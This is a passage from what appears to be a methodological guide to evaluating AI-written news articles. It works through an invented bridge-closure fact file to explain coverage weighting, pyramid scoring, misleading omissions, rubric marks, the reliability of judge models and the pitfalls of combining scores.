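Coverage = total weight of the facts used / total weight of the facts in the file

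The 600-word article came from the feature version of the file, whose notebook entries would need their own weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses only the original 20 facts and their weights for a news report. The article includes five of the six essential facts: the closure, the cracks, the 2024 recommendation, the county's failure to make the repairs and the detour. It also includes four of the eight supporting facts: the £900,000 estimate, the lack of a reopening date, the school bus and the baker's sales.

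Coverage = (5 × 3 + 4 × 1) / 26 = 19 / 26 ≈ 73%

The three-sentence version scores 7 out of 26, or 27%, for reporting the closure, the cracks and the lack of a reopening date. It gets no credit for the detour because it doesn't give the detour's length.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) applies the same formula to chatbots' answers. It also finds that writing more is an inefficient way to cover more facts. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact a good answer should contain, and covered 44.4% of those facts. GPT-4o mini covered 42.6% with 5.2 claims per fact, and the evidence supported a larger share of its claims. Both models are old, and this comparison treated all facts as equally important.

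Weighting alone doesn't stop a writer from including every fact in the file. That article would still score 26 out of 26, because irrelevant facts neither raise nor lower the score. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) says that a similar score has to be balanced against the length of the answer. In the bridge assignment, the word limit provides that balance, because irrelevant facts take space from useful ones.

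Reporting how many irrelevant facts the article includes and how many words they take up is enough. Giving them a negative weight would be too harsh, because a good writer may find a use for one. The 600-word article includes one, about the railings.

### Where the weights come from

The weights in the bridge file come from three editors who rated the facts separately. Weights can also be set by having several people write the article and counting how many of them use each fact. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduced this approach, called the pyramid method, for summaries of news coverage. Of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four included the fact that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that fact has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so the year has a weight of 3. The facts form a pyramid when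 sorted by weight, with a few that everyone used at the top and many that only one person used at the bottom.

The original pyramid score divides the total weight of the facts in a new summary by the highest total weight possible for the same number of facts. The bridge article uses ten facts, including the railings. With the editors' weights, those facts total 19 and the best ten would total 22, so the article would score 19/22, or 86%. But this version favors short texts, and the three-sentence article would score 7/9, or 78%.

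*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) found that a modified score worked better. It bases the best possible total on the average number of facts in the human summaries instead of the number in the summary being scored. If journalists used 12 facts on average, the best possible total would be 24. The bridge article would then score 79% and the three-sentence one 29%.

Annotators agree fairly well when they apply the method. When Nenkova and Passonneau each divided the same four summaries into facts, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 out of 1. In a larger trial in 2005, untrained volunteers checked new summaries against finished pyramids, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. The modified scores they gave the summaries still correlated at 0.78 or higher, probably because many disagreements over single facts cancelled out.

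The method also needs several writers for each set of facts. With only one human summary as the standard, Nenkova and colleagues estimated a 35% chance of misjudging how two summaries compared, such as by finding a difference where none existed. With five, the chance fell to 10%, and the worse summary never came out clearly ahead. Those figures come from three sets of ten 100-word summaries, so longer articles may need more writers. Even with five writers per set, a benchmark of 30 sets of facts would need 150 articles by journalists before it could test any models.

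*QAPyramid* (2024) also notes that several reference summaries and expert annotation are expensive, and that results are hard to reproduce when annotators divide a text into different units. A numbered fact file avoids the problem of differing units because everyone works from the same list.

A more serious objection is that counting treats the usual choice as the right one. If four of the five journalists leave out the 2024 inspection report, it gets a weight of 1, and a model that also omits it loses almost no credit. Editors can call a fact essential even if most writers miss it. Their ratings are subjective, though. Nenkova and colleagues say the same of a similar division into vital and non-vital facts, and nobody seems to have measured how closely news editors agree. Benchmark designers should therefore publish each editor's ratings, and can also check them against the articles from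 the pilot. If both journalists left out a fact that the editors called essential, the editors should reconsider its rating.

A language model is a poor substitute for the editors. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites research showing that models' judgments of what matters agree only weakly with people's. Lin and colleagues trained a system on which sentences clinicians had included in past summaries, and it predicted the clinicians' choices better than a model that was only given instructions. A newspaper with an archive of notes and finished articles could train a similar system, but it would also learn the newsroom's bad habits.

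### Deciding whether the article uses a fact

For each fact in the file, the grader checks whether someone who read only the article would learn it. Grading sentence by sentence would be confusing, because good writers combine facts. This sentence uses facts 1, 2 and 3 and earns full marks for all three: "The county closed the bridge a day after inspectors found cracks in two beams that a 2024 report had said needed repairs." A fact that appears twice counts once. The wording doesn't matter, so "£900,000, five times the 2024 estimate" uses fact 9, because the reader can work out that the estimate was £180,000.

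The 600-word article gives the wrong date for the closure but still gets the points for fact 1. Coverage measures whether the writer chose the fact, and the grader has already counted the wrong date as an error.

Partial use is harder to grade. *The Great Nugget Recall* compared people with GPT-4o on the same facts and answers. People judged that an answer partly contained a fact in 3.5% to 6.6% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in about 18%. The main score in that study gives no credit for partial use, so the choice of grader can change the result. Most such disputes can be avoided in the bridge file by marking the part of each fact that an article has to include. For fact 5 that part is the number of kilometres. For fact 2 it is the cracks, so an article can say "beams" instead of "two main beams".

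A model can probably do much of this matching. When GPT-4o only had to find facts from a human-edited list in the answers, its ranking of systems on a single question had an average correlation of 0.66 with the human ranking, compared with 0.49 when it also wrote the list. Averaged over many questions, even the rankings from fully automatic scores were similar to the human ones. So a model may be good enough to compare writers across 30 files, but a person should check any score before it is quoted for a single article.

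Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are hard to detect because there is no text to inspect. They tested detectors on 80 pairs of summaries that differed in whether they included a certain fact, often a qualification, a quantity or the reason for a decision. The best detector that compared the summary with the fact scored 0.640, where 0.5 is chance. That detector was a small model, and a current judge model may do much better.

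Their own method changes a fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should drop if the summary contains the fact. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, but the probability also changed when the researchers only reworded the fact. After they adjusted for that, a simpler version that makes only one change per fact scored 0.591 to 0.624. For now, these results are a reason to test any automatic checker on articles with known omissions, including missing caveats.

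### How GAMUT handles facts that belong together

A weighted list treats every fact as separate. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, argue that this misrepresents most good answers. Their benchmark, GAMUT, comes from Meta AI and has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Its rubrics contain five types of item:

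| Type of item | What a good answer needs | A Sallow Bridge equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One particular fact | The length of the detour |
| Strict list | Every item | Both household counts |
| Flexible list | Enough items, but no particular one | At least one effect on daily life, such as the earlier school bus or the baker's lost sales |
| Process | Steps in the right order | The 2024 recommendation, then the cracks, then the closure |
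| Relationship | How two things are connected | The score of 31 is below the county's limit of 35 |

Fixed rules turn each item into yes-or-no checks, because judge models are more consistent on narrow questions. A process, for example, becomes one check for each step and another for the order. In GAMUT, 98% of the questions have at least one item that is more than a single fact. The flexible list would be especially useful for Sallow Bridge, since a writer who chooses the school bus over the bakery hasn't made a mistake.

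Each check belongs to one of three levels of importance. Within each level, the score is:

Score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

M is the number of checks the answer meets, P the number it partly meets, S the number it misses and C the number it contradicts. The final score weights the three levels at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

GAMUT penalizes contradictions severely. Of the six essential facts, the bridge article gets four right, gives the wrong date for one and omits one. Under GAMUT's formula it would score (4 − 2) / (4 + 1 + 2), or 29%, instead of the 83% it gets for using five of six. So severe a penalty makes sense in a benchmark with no separate measure of fidelity, but the bridge test has one.

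Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | GAMUT score | Checks missed | Checks contradicted | Score when the question named the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 47.2% |

Every model missed far more checks than it contradicted. Claude contradicted the fewest but missed many more than Gemini, so a test that counted only contradictions would have ranked them differently.

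Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged instead, the ranking stayed the same and no score moved by more than 1.8 points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had also drafted the questions and rubrics, which people then revised. If the revised rubrics still reflect what Gemini would include in a complete answer, it could have an advantage under any judge.

GAMUT tests what models know or can recognise, and its scores are weak evidence of how well they select facts from a file. Extra material doesn't lower the score unless it contradicts a check, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a writer can leave things out. It also has no item type for a fact that is needed only if the article uses another one. A strict list would require both household counts in every article, even a short one that sensibly gives neither.

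### Omissions that make a true article unfair

The bridge article reports Anneke Dorsall's count of 65 households but not the county's count of 40. The statement is accurate and names its source, so it passes the checks for fidelity and attribution. The article loses all three points for fact 6, which requires both figures, but so would an article with neither figure. The one-sided article is worse, because its readers don't know that anyone disputes the number.

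A benchmark can catch this with required pairs. Before anyone writes, the editors list the facts and quotations that would mislead readers on their own, along with what has to accompany each:

| If the article uses | It must also use | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Either household count (6a or 6b) | The other count | Readers take a disputed figure as settled |
| The condition score of 31 (7) | The county's threshold of 35 out of 100 (8) | Readers can't tell how bad the score is |
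| Pellimore's "as soon as we knew" (Q1) | The 2024 recommendation (3) | The county looks prompter than the records show |
| Councillor Maud Tillerby's accusation that the county ignored the warning | Pellimore's "as soon as we knew" (Q1) | Readers hear the accusation but not the county's account |

In most pairs, only one fact requires the other. An article that quotes Pellimore needs the 2024 recommendation, but it can report the recommendation without quoting Pellimore. The two facts should also be close together, because a reader who sees "65 homes" near the top may never reach the county's figure in the last paragraph. The bridge article uses material from three of these pairs and breaks one. That result should be reported separately, next to the coverage score, so that a high score doesn't hide it.

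The editors shouldn't write a pair for every fact that favours the other side. Under British broadcasting law, a programme can treat someone unfairly through the way it has "selected or arranged" its material, according to procedures reproduced by Discover Leveson, an archive of an inquiry into the British press. But in *Complaint by Dalradian Gold Limited (DGL) about Good Morning Ulster*, the British broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, decided that a programme hadn't omitted material facts unfairly. A reporter had said that a mining company was "guilty of environmental breaches", and the company objected that the environment agency had found no evidence on which to base a prosecution. A reasonable test for including a pair in a benchmark is whether the second fact would change what most readers conclude from the first.

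Caveats, such as the fact that the baker's sales figure comes from a single day, deserve particular attention. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* cites research that found models' summaries of scientific studies often leave out details that limit the scope of a result.

Editors won't think of every misleading omission in advance. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find the ones editors miss. They had a model interpret a news event from only the headline and picture, then from the full article, and looked for important differences between the two interpretations. In one example, the preview suggests a crackdown on illegal actors, while the article stresses public concern that the operations were hitting ordinary immigrants. Most of the misleading previews they studied left out a specific piece of background rather than changing the whole frame of the story.

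The models often missed these omissions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, recognised 95% of the fair previews but only 42% of the misleading ones. A version trained to reason caught 71% of the misleading ones but wrongly flagged about a third of the fair ones. The largest model tested caught 76% of the misleading ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. These rates may not carry over to articles, which have much more room for context than headlines, but the procedure could. One person would read only the Sallow Bridge article and another only the file, and each would write down what happened and who was responsible. If their accounts differed, the grader would look for the missing fact that explains why.

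### Matching one journalist's choices

Instead of weighting the facts, some benchmarks compare an article's facts with those in a single reference article. This simpler method is appealing because published articles are plentiful and show which facts a professional chose under real constraints, rather than which ones an editor later says were important.

NewsAgent compares its agents' choice of background with a reporter's, but Chien and colleagues warn that a closer match doesn't guarantee a better article. In one version of their test, GPT-4o chose an action first and filled in the details afterwards. The share of its selected material that the reporter had also used rose from 0.327 to 0.635, but it found much less of the reporter's material overall. Its articles didn't win more comparisons. This supports the warning only weakly, because the judge model that compared the articles wasn't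 given the source material and could have rewarded padding.

Research on summaries gives stronger evidence that a single reference is unreliable. In a 2003 evaluation that used one human summary as the standard, Nenkova and Passonneau found that other people's summaries could score as low as 0.1, while machine-written ones could score as high as 0.5. Scores also varied under the pyramid method, where one summary got anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 depending on whose summary was the standard. With a single reference, a writer's score depends largely on whether the writer thinks like the person who wrote it.

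Weighting the facts only partly solves this problem, because weights also favour an angle. An article about how the closure is changing daily life in Marrowby might reasonably spend fewer words on the inspections than the editors expected. If the editors agree beforehand that two angles are acceptable, they can set weights for each and give the article the higher of its two scores. They shouldn't do this for an angle that leaves out the 2024 recommendation, since they have already decided to send back any article that omits it.

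Human articles still help interpret the scores. If five journalists wrote from the bridge file under the same rules and averaged 80%, the article's 73% would be slightly low, and a model that always scored 100% might be putting in as many facts as it can.

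## Judging the article as a piece of journalism

An article can report every essential fact about Sallow Bridge, name the source of each disputed figure and still be unpublishable. It may bury the old inspection report beneath a description of the river, or explain the closure in terms only an engineer would understand. Comparing the article with the fact file won't reveal these faults. Two editors may also dislike a draft for different reasons, but written criteria at least ensure that they judge the same things.

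### Criteria and marks

Seven criteria cover most of what an editor would look for in the bridge report:

| Criterion | What the grader asks | A weak Sallow Bridge article |
|---|---|---|
| News judgement in the opening | Do the first two sentences give the most important news? | Opens with the circus elephant |
| Angle | Does one main idea hold the article together? | Drifts from the inspections to the bakery to the trout |
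| Structure | Does each paragraph follow from the last, with the least important material at the end? | Leaves the 2024 report until the last paragraph |
| Explanation | Would a reader with no background understand it? | Gives two repair estimates without saying which is current |
| Fairness | Does each party's account appear close to the criticism of it? | Puts the baker's complaint at the top and the county's reply at the bottom |
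| Plain language | Could the writer have used fewer or simpler words? | Writes "infrastructure remediation" for "repairs" |
| Fit to the assignment | Does it suit the publication, its readers and the date? | Tells Marrowby's own newspaper readers where Marrowby is |

Some overlap with the coverage score is unavoidable, because an article that never mentions the 2024 report can't put it in the opening. For the other criteria, graders should judge how well the article uses what it includes and leave omissions to the coverage score.

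"Good" and "excellent" mean different things to different editors, so each mark needs a description of the article that earns it. This is one possible version for the opening, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Mark | News judgement in the opening |
|---|---|
| 1 (low) | After two sentences, a reader doesn't know that the county has closed the bridge. |
| 3 (middle) | The first sentence reports the closure, and the opening gives a reason or an effect, such as the cracks or the detour. It leaves out the 2024 recommendation. |
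| 5 (high) | A reader learns that the county has closed the bridge and that it hadn't made repairs recommended two years earlier. The wording is plain and specific. |

Openings that fall between two descriptions get a 2 or a 4. Here are two to try it on, both invented:

> **The detour opening**
>
> The people of Marrowby face a 14-kilometre detour this week after Sallow Bridge closed.

> **The warning opening**<br>
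> The county closed Sallow Bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two main beams. A 2024 report had recommended repairs to both, but the county had not made them.

The warning opening gets a 5. The detour opening gets a 2 because it reports the closure, but its first sentence could apply to any town with a bridge. Cutting that sentence would raise the mark only to 3, because the opening would still leave out the 2024 report.

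The detour opening also reads more smoothly, so the description has to specify what readers learn. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) gives examples of the same weakness from real newspapers, comparing articles that a detector labelled as wholly or partly AI-written with older ones by the same reporters. The newer articles have fewer specific details, vaguer references to time and loftier language, such as an agency "poised to lead the charge". These are selected excerpts, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

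The middle marks on a scale are easy to describe badly. Sahnan and colleagues worked with fact-checkers on five-point scales for articles that explain whether a claim is true, and several of the middle descriptions in their questionnaire begin with "Unsure". A grader who is certain that an article is mediocre would give the same mark as one who can't decide. Their scale for publishability is much clearer. A 2 means that the grader would rather start from scratch, a 3 that the article would save time as a first draft, a 4 that it needs some edits, and a 5 that it could be published as it is. The bridge rubric could end with the same question about publishability.

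### Marks or a choice between two articles

Many editors would find it easier to choose between the two openings than to decide whether one deserves a 4 or a 5. Choosing also avoids the problem of some editors marking more strictly than others, since an editor who never gives a 5 can still pick a winner.

Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a fiction benchmark. In earlier versions, each model wrote 500 short stories, each including ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a motivation. Seven judge models answered 16 questions about every story, and the average gave the writing model a score from 0 to 10. The last leaderboard to use these scores, in August 2025, covered 50 models. In later versions, judge models compare stories in pairs, and a statistical method turns the results into ratings.

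Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains the consequences of the switch but not the reason for it. A likely reason is that marks bunch together once most models write competent stories, while a judge can still prefer one competent story to another. The drawback is that the new ratings are relative, so a model's rating can change when other models join or leave the comparison, even though its own stories stay the same. Epoch AI stopped updating its page because its index of AI capabilities needs scores on a fixed scale.

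Marks are also useful to a newsroom because one model's article about Sallow Bridge could beat another's in 70% of comparisons and both could still need rewriting. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Six writers make 15 pairs for each fact file, so 30 files need 450 comparisons, or 900 if each pair appears in both orders. It makes sense to mark every article first, then compare pairs only for writers whose marks are too close to separate.

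### How far judge models agree with people

Hiring editors for hundreds of comparisons is expensive, so most benchmarks use a judge model. Chien and colleagues compared theirs with human judgments before relying on it for NewsAgent. They took 100 published articles and had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each write a version, which gave three articles per event and 300 pairs in all. Two people chose the better article in each pair without knowing who had written it, and the order was random. The researchers dropped any pair on which the two disagreed or either called a tie, leaving 283.

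The judge models then compared the same pairs in two ways. In one, the model picked the better article. In the other, it first named a winner on each of six points, with a brief reason for each, and then chose overall.

| Judge model | Agreement with people, one overall choice | Agreement with people, point by point first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 69% |

GPT-4's overall choice was hardly better than the 50% expected from chance. The gain from going point by point was large and appeared in models from two companies. Those models are old, though, and a current one may need less help. Dropping the disputed pairs removed the hardest cases, so agreement on a full set of articles would probably be lower.

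The two people agreed on a winner in 94% of the pairs, which is surprisingly high for a judgement of prose. Perhaps the three writers' styles were easy to tell apart and both people happened to like the same one. Chien and colleagues don't describe the two people as journalists, so their verdicts may not match an editor's.

A judge model can also give inconsistent verdicts, which can be tested without human raters. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judge models, all from 2025 or earlier, then compared the summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. When the judges had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges tended to favour whichever summary was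 next to the original article.

Adding an "equal" option and making the judge consider each criterion separately cut this inconsistency by 44% to 65%. That fits the NewsAgent result, although the two studies measured different things. A consistent judge can still be a poor one, for instance if it always prefers the pompous article, and Zarei and colleagues note that their tests don't show agreement with human preferences.

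### Length, polish and a model's own style

The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that Zarei and colleagues counted as decided, even though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The researchers then had the models rewrite each summary until it was within 10% of a target length. The average difference in length fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

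A preference for length can be justified, because a longer text may contain more of what readers need. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell padding from completeness by giving them some responses padded mostly with filler and others that were longer because they were more complete. Claude marked the filler down slightly and chose the complete response 96% of the time. All five judges could recognise completeness when the longer response was better.

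A detailed rubric seems to reduce bias towards length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges marked short answers against a list of criteria. For any one question, longer answers scored higher because they tended to meet more of the criteria. But writers whose answers averaged about 520 characters scored no better overall than those who averaged about 230. In *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of longer writing, scores fell with length on two kinds of task. Bias towards length therefore depends on the judge and the instructions, and benchmark builders have to measure it for the judge they use.

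The bridge assignment's 250-word limit removes much of the effect of length on scores, but polish is harder to control. To check for its influence, a benchmark builder could take a sound article on Sallow Bridge and make a second version with the same facts in the same order but grander wording, such as "a vital artery" for "the bridge". If the judge scores the grander version higher on plain language, it isn't applying that criterion.

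It is less clear whether judge models favour their own writing. Sahnan and colleagues cite research finding that models give higher marks to machine-written text. In the Guardian test, however, GPT-OSS-120b both wrote and judged summaries, and overall it did not favour its own more than the other judges did. That result covers only one model, and the summaries had a tight word limit, which leaves little room for a distinctive style. A cautious benchmark builder would use judges from at least two companies and check whether any judge ranks its own company's models higher than the other judges do.

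Even a fair judge model may grade articles differently from people. In *KnowledgeGain*, people and a judge model marked the same science articles for accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. The correlation between the two sets of marks was only 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

A builder should therefore have editors mark a sample of articles from the benchmark itself, perhaps 60 of them, and have the judge model mark the same ones. The sample should include some articles of nearly equal quality, since the judge is most likely to fail on those. If the judge matches the editors on structure but not on fairness, people can keep marking fairness.

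### Professionals and ordinary readers

The choice of human judges can change the result as much as the choice of model. Sahnan and colleagues asked professional fact-checkers to rate articles about 12 claims on climate change. For each claim, they rated one article published by a fact-checking organisation and three written by machines. One machine-written article came from a plain prompt to GPT-4o mini, and another from Storm, a system for writing encyclopedia-style articles. The third came from QRAFT, the researchers' own system, in which one model plans, another writes, and a third acts as the editor and asks the writer questions. All three systems received the claim, the verdict and a set of evidence documents, so the task is similar to writing from a fact file.

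The fact-checkers didn't know which article was which. Their average marks, out of 5, were:

| Article | Publishability | Use of evidence | Easy to understand | Explains why the claim matters | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by fact-checkers | 4.83 | 4.79 | 4.66 | 3.25 | 5.00 |
| QRAFT | 3.25 | 3.45 | 4.16 | 3.75 | 4.47 |
| GPT-4o mini, plain prompt | 3.16 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 2.83 | 4.41 |
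| Storm | 2.00 | 3.29 | 3.50 | 3.41 | 3.75 |

A publishability score just above 3 means that QRAFT's articles could serve as first drafts. The fact-checkers complained that the articles were repetitive, included irrelevant detail, and reported relevant figures without using them to make an argument. One article gave the amount of carbon dioxide released by burning fossil fuels but never connected it to the claim, which was that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. An article about Sallow Bridge would have the same fault if it gave the 2024 recommendation and the closure in separate paragraphs without linking them.

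Twelve claims is a small sample, and fact-checkers may have recognised some of the published articles. Even so, the gap of about 1.6 points in publishability is too large to dismiss. But it is weak evidence about current models, because QRAFT ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

A judge model scored QRAFT's articles much higher than the fact-checkers did, giving them 4.56 for their use of evidence, compared with 3.45. The difference could partly come from the samples, because the judge model scored articles on 1,227 claims and the fact-checkers saw only 12.

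By contrast, ordinary readers preferred AI-written stories in a more recent test. *Data Journalist Agent* reports a blind comparison between published data stories written by humans and ones that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from the same data, using the Data2Story system. Researchers recruited 53 people online, and each read one pair in random order. The AI version was preferred by 39 readers and the human version by 13, with one tie. On a scale of 1 to 7, the AI stories averaged 4.21 and the human ones 3.38.

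The readers judged whole web pages, with charts and interactive features as well as prose. The AI version's biggest lead, 1.49 points, was for transparency about data and methods. Data2Story links nearly every claim to its evidence, which few newspapers do. Against stories from The Pudding, whose designers may spend weeks on a piece, the result was a statistical tie. *Data Journalist Agent* concludes that human journalists keep a clear edge in choosing an angle. The readers' scores don't show that edge, since the AI stories also led on narrative and on the value of their insights. No working journalists took part, and they might have noticed an edge that these readers missed.

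*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compares how experts and lay readers judged the same texts. When models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, experts chose the human writing 82.7% of the time, while lay readers chose it 44.0% of the time and so showed no clear preference. Lay readers often praised writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow. After the researchers trained models further on high-quality books, experts chose the AI writing 62.2% of the time. Evidently the experts had been reacting to something in the prose that further training could change. The study is about literary writing, so its percentages don't carry over to a 250-word news report.

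Judging the article takes both readers and editors. A newspaper needs readers to understand its articles, and only they can show whether an article is clear to them. But readers of the Sallow Bridge report can't tell that a better angle was available, because they have never seen the file of facts. Editors who have read the file should mark news judgement, angle and structure. Someone who knows about bridges, or at least about local government, should also check the explanation and whether the article is fair to the county.

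The best way to find out what readers have learned from an article is to test them. In *KnowledgeGain*, people answered six questions on a topic before and after reading about it. When people chose between two systems' articles, they preferred one system's 87% of the time, but its readers answered only slightly more questions correctly afterwards (88.1%, against 85.5% for the other system). Readers can therefore strongly prefer one system's articles while learning little more from them. For the bridge report, the questions could include how long ago the county knew that the beams needed repairs.

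### Hiding the writer and measuring agreement

Judges shouldn't know who wrote an article. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a study of fiction in which readers often gave AI stories the better marks until they learned who had written them. Opinions about AI, for or against it, could easily affect marks for news too.

Hiding the writer's identity seems to work with ordinary readers. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found that they couldn't reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. An editor who reads AI drafts every day may do better. The benchmark's builder can remove clues such as bylines and unusual formatting, and ask judges at the end to guess who wrote each article. If most guesses are right, the comparison wasn't blind.

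Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped after about 30 judgements in a row, which they attributed to fatigue. Few participants can have reached 30, since the average was about two judgements each, but keeping sessions short is still sensible.

Judges need practice with the rubric before they mark anything. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of writing pairs, including non-fiction, from a project in which 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply the scale the same way. A pair stayed in the set only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores clearly differed. This filter makes the answer key reliable but, as in NewsAgent's check, leaves out the close cases.

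The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two judges give the same answer, but it can flatter them. Suppose two editors each compare 100 pairs of articles, one by a journalist and one by a model, and each prefers the journalist's in 80 of them. Even if they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

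κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the editors agree on 74 pairs, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, because 74% agreement is only slightly better than the 68% expected by chance. For marks on a scale, a weighted kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

The rate at which editors agree with one another is also a fair target for the judge model. If editors agree on 75% of pairs, a judge model that agrees with them on 72% is doing about as well as another editor would. The same 72% would be poor if editors agreed with one another on 95% of pairs.

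### Journalists as the baseline

A score of 3.6 for a model's articles is hard to interpret without knowing what journalists would score when writing from the same file. Published articles are an imperfect baseline because their writers usually had more than the file to work with.

For *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?*, Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2024) gathered about 650,000 news articles covering 250,000 press releases. They picked 300 cases in which the article challenged the release instead of repeating it. Models read each release and suggested angles and kinds of source to pursue, and GPT-4 compared these suggestions with what the journalist had done. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on journalists' choices, had an F1 of 63.6 out of 100 for angles but only 27.9 for sources. Two journalists also rated the suggestions for creativity, and the human ideas scored higher.

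These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparison was also uneven, because a journalist may find the best angle late in their reporting, while the models had only the press release. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that treating the journalists' choices as the gold standard may have penalised plans that were different but just as good.

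Their creativity scale could still help with the angle criterion. It gives 1 or 2 for a surface-level response to the press release, 3 or 4 for a response that covers the bigger picture, and 5 for a new direction. For Sallow Bridge, reporting only the closure would be surface-level, and connecting it to the repairs the county didn't make would cover the bigger picture. A new direction might need reporting that the rules forbid, so a benchmark shouldn't require one.

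For a fair baseline, several journalists write from the Sallow Bridge file under the same rules and word limit as the models. They should include experienced reporters as well as beginners, because beating one trainee doesn't show that a model can match a newsroom. The journalists' and models' articles must also get the same amount of editing. Published articles have usually been edited, so comparing them with a model's first draft measures the editor's work as well as the writer's. The builder can either leave every article unedited or have the same editor spend ten minutes on each.

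The journalists' articles also test the rubric. If editors give an experienced reporter and a beginner the same marks but clearly prefer the experienced reporter's work, the criteria leave out something the editors value.

### Whether quality is too varied to score

Some journalists would object that no rubric can judge an article as journalism, because good articles are good in different ways. For example, one editor may want the news in eight words while another will wait a paragraph for it. Participants in the Northwestern workshop had similar doubts about using one set of measures for every kind of story. A rubric might also teach models to write the same safe article every time, with the warning in the first two sentences and a quotation in the third paragraph.

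Sahnan and colleagues' results support part of this objection. The published articles scored 3.25 for explaining why the claim was worth checking, lower than QRAFT's articles did. The fact-checkers said that some organisations would accept an article without that explanation, while their own might not. They also disagreed about evidence, because some organisations insist on official documents and others accept news reports. If a benchmark used one organisation's rules as its standard, competent fact-checkers who followed different rules would lose marks.

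Yet the same fact-checkers consistently ranked the published articles best. People can disagree about a criterion and still agree about which article they would publish, especially when one is much better. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, too, the experts often gave similar reasons for their preferences, even though their judgments were subjective.

Editors may agree less as models improve. They can easily agree that a repetitive draft is worse than a finished article, but it is much harder to agree on which of two good reports about Sallow Bridge has the better structure. Quality scores are therefore more reliable for separating publishable articles from unpublishable ones than for ranking the best few writers, where close rankings may reflect the taste of the editors who took part.

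A precise assignment removes some of the remaining disagreement. The bridge article is for Marrowby's weekly newspaper, so its editors can judge whether the article suits that paper, which is easier than judging whether it is good journalism in general. A magazine could use the same file with a different assignment and description of a strong opening. If the editors accept two angles, the rubric needs a description for each.

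The builder should publish each editor's mark along with the average. If three editors give an opening 2, 5 and 5, the average of 4 doesn't show that one of them would have rewritten it. The builder should ask that editor why. The answer may show that a description is vague, and the builder can then fix it before the editors mark the rest. If the editor understood the description but prefers a slower opening, the disagreement is real and should stay in the results.

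## Combining the scores and comparing models

The 600-word article on Sallow Bridge has a fidelity of 85% and a coverage of 73%. Suppose its editors also give it an average quality mark of 4.2 out of 5. That becomes 80% on a scale where 1 is 0% and 5 is 100%. The plain average of the three scores is 79%.

Suppose another writer turns in a dull article with the same coverage and no errors. The editors give it 3 out of 5, or 50%, so its average is 74%. The article that changes Pellimore's words and states as fact that the county ignored a warning has a higher average.

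A plain average lets slightly better prose make up for errors. The bridge article has 40 claims, so one fabricated quotation lowers its fidelity score by 2.5 percentage points. Raising its quality mark from 4.2 to 4.3 adds 2.5 points to its quality score, which cancels the loss.

### Weights, gates and separate scores

Giving fidelity more weight makes a fabricated quotation harder to offset, but still possible. If fidelity counts for 60% and the other two scores for 20% each, the bridge article gets 82% and the dull one 85%. But a gain of about a third of a quality mark now offsets a fabricated quotation, up from a tenth. An article with that single error and the bridge article's other scores would get 89% and beat the dull one.

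Changing the weights again won't solve this. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that under any weighted average of two or more scores, a system that scores zero on the critical measure and 100% on everything else can still beat a mediocre one. With the 60/20/20 weights, an article with no fidelity but perfect coverage and prose gets 40%, which beats an article that scores 35% on all three.

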